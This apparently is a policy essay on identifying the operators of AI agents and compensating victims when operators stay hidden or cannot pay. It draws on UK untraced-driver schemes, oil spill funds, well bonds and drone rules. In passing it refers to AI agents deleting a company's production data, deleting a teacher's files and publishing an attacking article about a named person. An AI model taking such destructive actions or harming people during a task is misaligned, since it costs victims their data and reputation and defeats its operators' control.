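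On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance is intended for developers, vendors and operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted by TinyFish). That advice would have helped PocketOS, which lacked a recent separate backup.

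All three documents are for organisations that are willing to take advice. Someone who wants to run an agent anonymously can ignore them.

### Whether refusing service is enough

A registry cannot force someone to sign up, because they can download an open-weight model, run it at home and remove any software that reports to the registry. Blycha and colleagues accept that AULA would affect an unregistered agent only when other people's systems refused to interact with it.

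They argue that refusing service can still do much to stop an agent. An agent on a private machine usually needs other people's services, such as an email account or a payment company, and these providers can refuse it without finding the machine. An organisation can adopt this rule by itself, and some banks already block outside agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent, establish what the customer authorised or decide who is liable. Participants in a workshop run by the Institute for Security and Technology expected platforms to require strict identification if the platforms were liable for the harm, which is one argument for making hosts liable.

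How many services must take part depends on the harm. Shutting an agent down by refusing to host it would take almost universal cooperation, because the agent could keep running even if 99 hosts out of 100 refused it. But a service can protect what it controls on its own. For example, a bank that refuses unidentified agents can stop them from logging in to its customers' accounts. China's system doesn't require operators to register or services to check.

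Refusing service doesn't stop a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because an intruder doesn't request it. To stop the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent used a valid token, Railway would have had to require proof of the agent's identity and authority as well as the token.

An agent can also pretend to be a person. If a website asks agents for credentials but lets people in without them, a dishonest operator will not disclose that the visitor is an agent. To prevent this, the website would have to verify everyone or restrict what unverified visitors can do. Either way, rules for agents would also affect people who have never used one.

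### False identities

A real person can register an agent on behalf of someone else. He and colleagues expect this to happen in China, because every real-name system has produced a black market in verified accounts. Since the ministry checks each person only once, someone who sells their identity for $50 could register any number of agents. A trace could then follow the system's rules correctly and still lead to a person who knows almost nothing about the harm and can't pay for it.

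The trace would still lead investigators to the seller, who might remember who paid them. Checking the seller's face again for every agent would make the trade more expensive. *Binding Agent ID*'s biometric check would stop a buyer from activating the agent alone, but not with the seller's help. AULA's registrar could refuse to register more agents for anyone whose earlier ones had been revoked, which would limit how often a criminal could reuse the same identity.

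### What lawful users would lose

People have good reasons to run an agent without giving their name. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may want an agent to search for housing. A small business may not want every platform it deals with to know who is behind its inquiries. He et al. share this concern about companies' privacy and criticise the common industry view that no agent should be anonymous.

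Their own system only partly solves the problem. An agent keeps the same public identifier everywhere, so services could combine their records of what it did. If it books appointments for one household, those records may identify the family even if nobody traces the agent. Face recognition also fails more often for some groups, which could leave people in them unable to register. A government that starts by tracing serious criminals may later use the same power for minor offences or routine surveillance. He and colleagues consider the design defensible only where courts genuinely restrain the authorities, and decline to judge whether China meets that condition. AULA would keep names out of its public registry, but its registrar would still hold them and disclose them as local law required.

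Services could reduce the loss by asking for proof only when an agent does something risky. An agent could read public web pages without identification but need a credential to move money or delete data. Publishing is the hardest case. A rule requiring agents to have a traceable owner before they post about people would have covered the article attacking Shambaugh. But people have long published anonymously for good reasons, and many now write with AI, so a website would struggle to apply the rule to agents without also unmasking some anonymous human writers.

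## How other industries pay for harm by untraced or insolvent parties

Some operators will stay hidden whatever identification rules a country adopts, and some that investigators find will have no money. Drivers, shipowners and oil companies have posed the same two problems for decades. Governments have mostly responded by making the whole industry pay into a fund or making each company set money aside in advance.

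### Drivers who flee or have no insurance

Drivers in Britain must have insurance for harm they do to other people. If a driver flees or has no insurance, the victim can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a non-profit company that motor insurers control and fund through a yearly levy. According to MIB's *Business Plan 2026*, this year's levy is £533.1 million. That is roughly £13 for each of the 42 million policies on MIB's database, and insurers presumably pass the cost on to policyholders.

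The *Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), a contract between the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) and the UK government, covers death, injury and some property damage when nobody can identify the driver. MIB pays only if the driver would probably have owed damages, so a pedestrian who stepped out in front of a careful driver gets nothing. A successful claimant receives what a court would have awarded. MIB investigates at its own expense and must show the claimant its evidence and reasons.

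The rules for property are much stricter. If the vehicle is unidentified, MIB pays for damaged property only when it has also paid someone for a death or significant injury in the same accident, and then only for losses above £400. Someone who returns to a parked car and finds it wrecked therefore cannot claim. Claimants must also report the accident to the police if MIB asks, partly to discourage fraud, according to MIB's *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement*.

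The scheme is good at paying victims. MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* records 14,712 new hit-and-run claims and 8,206 claims against uninsured drivers. MIB settled the claims of more than 34,000 people that year, paid out over £400 million, and cut the time to settle a claim from 320 days to 271. It is much worse at making the wrongdoers pay. In its 2026 budget, MIB expects to recover £18 million against £456.3 million in claims payments, or about 4%, even though it knows who many of the uninsured drivers are.

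MIB has had more success with prevention, because it can compare a list of vehicles with a list of policies. In 2024 it sent 961,844 letters to drivers who seemed uninsured, and 627,053 people corrected their insurance status. Claims against uninsured drivers have fallen from 25,000 a year in 2004 to about 9,000, although MIB says progress has recently stalled.

### Oil spills from unidentified ships

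The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay for damage from tanker spills in their member states. The shipowner is liable first and must carry insurance, but can usually limit its liability according to the ship's tonnage. If that doesn't cover the damage, the main fund, which has 123 member states, pays the rest, up to a limit. IOPC Funds (2022) gives the maximum for one incident as 203 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. Lloyd's List put this at $295 million for a spill in 2021. A supplementary fund with 34 members raises the total to about $1 billion.

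The IOPC Funds are financed by companies in member states that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). A refinery stays in one place, so it is easier to collect from than a ship, which can change its name, flag and owner. Each year the member states set a levy to cover the next year's expected payments, mostly for spills that have already happened. The levies due in March 2026 came to £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence for each tonne of oil that contributors received in 2024. Companies have paid 98% of their contributions, and the IOPC Funds have paid out £823 million since 1978.

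Claimants can get compensation from the IOPC Funds for an oil spill without identifying the ship, but they must prove that the oil came from one. In February 2021, tar washed up along the coast of Israel. Experts found that samples of it were crude oil from a single source. There were no offshore platforms or pipelines in the area, so the oil must have come from a tanker, and its composition suggested that a crew had recently washed out the tanks and dumped the residue. Israel suspected one particular tanker but had only circumstantial evidence. IOPC Funds' *The July 2021 sessions of the governing bodies* (2021) reports that the member states agreed to pay anyway and told the director to keep looking for the ship so that they could recover the money. If the experts had been unable to rule out a pipeline, the claim might have failed.

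The *Gulfstream*, a barge, sank off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still don't know who owned it. Angola arrested the tug that had been towing it after the tug entered restricted areas around oil fields, but the tug escaped six months later and has not been recaptured. An action in rem depends on the power to arrest a vessel, and that power can fail even when the vessel is in custody. By the end of 2025 the main fund had paid victims about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million). In 2024 Trinidad and Tobago received no oil that counts towards contributions, so victims can be compensated even where local companies contribute nothing.

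The growing "dark fleet" of unsafe, uninsured tankers, many of them used to avoid sanctions, could strain this system. At a meeting in November 2025, several governments worried about the cost to the IOPC Funds, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025). The main fund was designed to top up shipowners' insurance and would cost much more if it had to replace that insurance.

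### Bonds for abandoned wells

A company that drills for oil or gas on US federal land must post a bond with the Bureau of Land Management. If the company goes bankrupt or leaves without cleaning up, the bureau can use the bond to plug the wells and restore the site. A bond should work better here than almost anywhere, because no victim has to prove anything, the regulator knows where each well is, and every well eventually needs plugging.

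In practice the bonds have been far too small. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog, reports that the minimums went unchanged for more than 60 years. A company could cover all its wells in one state with a $25,000 bond, an amount set in 1951. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the average bond was worth $2,122 per well in 2018, down slightly from 2008. It judged 84% of the bonds likely to fall short of clean-up costs, according to HSE Now. GAO also counted almost 2,300 wells that had been idle since 2008. iNFOnews' *Cleanup of abandoned oil, gas wells could cost US* reports that these could cost the government $46 million to $333 million.

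In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for a whole state, and abolished the nationwide bond. Companies had until June 2026 to increase their existing statewide bonds. That month, the Trump administration proposed cutting the statewide minimum back to $25,000 (Oil & Gas Watch, *Trump Administration proposes shifting billions in well plugging costs to taxpayers*, 2026). Critics quoted in *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (Llanes, 2026) say this would shift clean-up costs to taxpayers. Utah is moving in the opposite direction with a rule that is stricter on riskier companies, according to *The oil well bonding system is broken* (Reynolds, 2026). GAO notes that some states also charge the industry fees to cover costs that bonds don't.

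A bond for AI operators could fail for the same reasons. Inflation would erode a fixed amount, and companies would lobby to keep it low. If one bond covered any number of agents, each copy would also reduce the amount available per agent. A $100,000 bond would provide only $100 per agent if the operator ran a thousand copies. Nobody can predict how much damage an agent might do, whereas the cost of plugging a well is fairly predictable.

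### Tracing the operators of small drones

Drones are closer to AI agents, because hobbyists can buy them cheaply and operate them out of sight. In the United States, most drones over 250 grams must be on a federal register. Since March 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also enforced its Remote ID rule, which requires registered drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position, and the position of the controller or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to a name. China's system for agents also hides the operator's name from the public.

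The register held roughly 800,000 drones in late 2024, but nobody knows how many drones are missing from it, so the compliance rate is unknown. Federal auditors found in 2024 that many local police officers knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA was still developing the system that would give them owners' details. If police can't look up the number a drone broadcasts, it is of little use to a victim.

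Failing to trace an operator can also harm innocent people. In December 2018, reports of drones over Gatwick Airport near London disrupted about 1,000 flights. The police never found an operator, but they arrested a local couple who had nothing to do with it and later paid them about £200,000 in compensation and legal costs. Remote ID would have helped only if the operator had left it switched on. Still, a drone's pilot usually has to be within a few miles of it, while an AI agent's operator could be on another continent.

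### Insurance for harm by AI

The motor and oil schemes both rely on ordinary insurance to pay first, but for AI that insurance is shrinking in some areas. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so we can't tell from them how many businesses have lost cover. But a small firm that has lost cover could be easy to find and still be unable to pay for harm its AI agent caused.

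The change matters less for deleted files because standard liability policies had long excluded lost electronic data. Businesses buy separate cyber insurance for such losses, and it mostly protects the buyer.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover in 2025 for losses caused by AI errors, with insurers at Lloyd's of London taking the risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Buyers have to identify themselves and describe their system, so these products help only when the operator is a known business.

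Insurers also have little data on which to base their prices. Haykel considers the shortage of loss data a critical obstacle to any compensation scheme for AI agents, because the scheme's managers could easily charge far too much or too little. Haykel suggests a federal incident reporting programme to help fill the gap. Such data would go out of date quickly, because insurance claims involving the chatbots of 2024 are a poor guide to losses from agents that can work unsupervised for days.

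### Proposals for an AI compensation fund

Haykel suggests starting with small no-fault schemes in areas where the harm is easy to define. One might cover unauthorised payments above a minimum amount made by financial agents. Victims would only have to show that they suffered a loss the scheme covers. One of Haykel's models for a broader scheme is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money.

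European institutions have discussed the idea for longer. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, best known for suggesting electronic persons, also asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance backed by a fund. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission supported funds for victims of unidentified or uninsured technology. It also suggested compensating victims of serious cybercrime, who often can't identify their attackers, as many countries compensate victims of violent crime. In 2020 the Parliament was more cautious and opposed using public money at EU level to fill gaps in insurance. The EU's product liability directive leaves such schemes to the member states.

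None of this is a working design. A fund would need at least a source of money, a test for claims, a limit on payments and a way to pursue operators who are found later.

**The levy** could fall on any of three groups.

| Who pays | Possible measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Revenue from their models | Few and easy to find | Someone who publishes an open model may earn nothing from it |
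| Hosts | Computing sold for running models | Covers customers who hide their identity | Misses agents on private machines |
| Operators | Number of agents they run | Charges the people who choose the risk | Hidden operators would not pay |

Hosts seem the best choice to pay the levy, because they are most like the companies that receive oil. Data centres are hard to move or hide, and hosts already measure what they sell. A minimum size, like the 150,000-tonne threshold for oil, would exempt small firms and volunteers. A levy on operators would be the hardest to collect. British authorities can count cars because each has a number plate, but an operator could register one agent and run fifty copies. Developers could pay part of the levy alongside hosts, which would raise some money for harm by open models that people run at home.

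**The test for claims** is harder. In Israel, experts could show that the oil came from a tanker by ruling out every other source. The equivalent for AI would be to show that an agent caused the harm, even if nobody knows whose it was. MJ Rathbun's activity log came close to showing this. But in the example of the teacher's files, the storage log would look the same if a human had deleted them. A fund for AI harm alone would reject many genuine victims for lack of proof. Covering serious cybercrime, as the expert group suggested, would avoid this problem because victims wouldn't have to show whether the intruder was a person or a program, but it would cost far more.

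MIB's test, which is whether the missing driver would have been liable, would not transfer well either. Skid marks or a witness can often establish a driver's liability, but a missing AI operator's liability may depend on private instructions that nobody can recover. A fund could instead test whether the agent did something that would be a legal wrong if a person had done it. The teacher's claim would probably pass that test. Scott Shambaugh's might not, because he doubted that the article about him was libellous. To decide his claim, the fund's staff would have to resolve questions about truth and opinion that courts find difficult.

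Even a victim who passed the test might have suffered a kind of harm that isn't covered. MIB's restriction on property claims probably exists because damage without an injury is common and easy to fake. Lost data is even easier to fake, since claimants could delete their own files. An AI fund that copied MIB's rule would turn away nearly everyone harmed in the incidents described so far, apart from the victims of the radiotherapy machine and the test car. The fund could instead ask for backup records or a report from the storage company, but for small claims, checking them could cost more than the loss.

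A cap on payouts would keep one disaster from emptying the fund. The oil spill funds set their caps per incident, which makes sense when one ship has one accident. If 10,000 copies of an agent share a flaw and each damages a different business, the fund's rules would have to state whether that is one incident or 10,000. Under a $300 million cap for a single incident, a million victims would receive an average of $300 each.

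**A right of recovery** would let the fund pursue an operator identified later. MIB can require a claimant to hand over the benefit of any court judgment, and passes on to the claimant anything it collects beyond what it paid. On MIB's record, recoveries would cover only a small part of the fund's cost, but they might still be worth pursuing. Unlike a single victim such as Shambaugh, a fund would have lawyers, experience and a financial reason to look for the operator. A fund that handled hundreds of similar cases could also notice that several led to the same account.

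### Whether a fund lets careless operators off

A fund changes little for an operator who is hidden or bankrupt, because that person was not going to pay anyway. The objection that a fund weakens incentives to prevent harm is stronger when the victim could have sued somebody. Haykel warns that developers may spend less on safety if a shared fund pays for the harm their agents do. If joining is voluntary, the safest companies may also stay out to avoid subsidising the others, leaving the fund to cover mostly riskier companies.

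Compulsory contributions would keep safe companies in the fund, but wouldn't make anyone more careful. MIB keeps some pressure on other parties by refusing to pay for losses the claimant is entitled to recover elsewhere, including from the claimant's own insurer. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have to pursue OpenAI instead of claiming from an AI fund. The rule is harsher on someone like the teacher, who might have to spend years suing a storage company first. For people with small claims, it seems better for the fund to pay the victim quickly and bring the lawsuit itself, as the US oil spill fund does.

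A host that verifies its customers and responds quickly to complaints could also pay a lower levy than one that accepts anonymous payment and ignores them, much as Utah wants riskier drilling companies to face stricter terms. An AI fund would need penalties for operators who evade whatever registration or insurance the law requires. The British fine for driving without insurance is £300, about half the price of an average policy, so a driver who is unlikely to be caught can save money by breaking the law. MIB wants the fine raised to £1,200.

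With a fund, careful people would still pay for careless ones. When a 2017 rule change made MIB pay for damage to some uninsured drivers' cars, its chief technical officer, Paul Ryman-Tubb, said that using honest motorists' money this way "seems crazy", according to MIB's *New Untraced Drivers Agreement and Supplementary Uninsured Drivers Agreement* (2017). MIB is now making a similar argument about self-driving cars. It wants victims of uninsured ones to receive compensation, but it also wants the right to recover the money from the manufacturer when the vehicle was at fault, so that motorists don't pay for failures of technology. Hosts could fairly ask for the same right against a developer whose model caused the harm. But without a fund, the victim bears the whole loss alone, and is usually no more to blame than the hosts.
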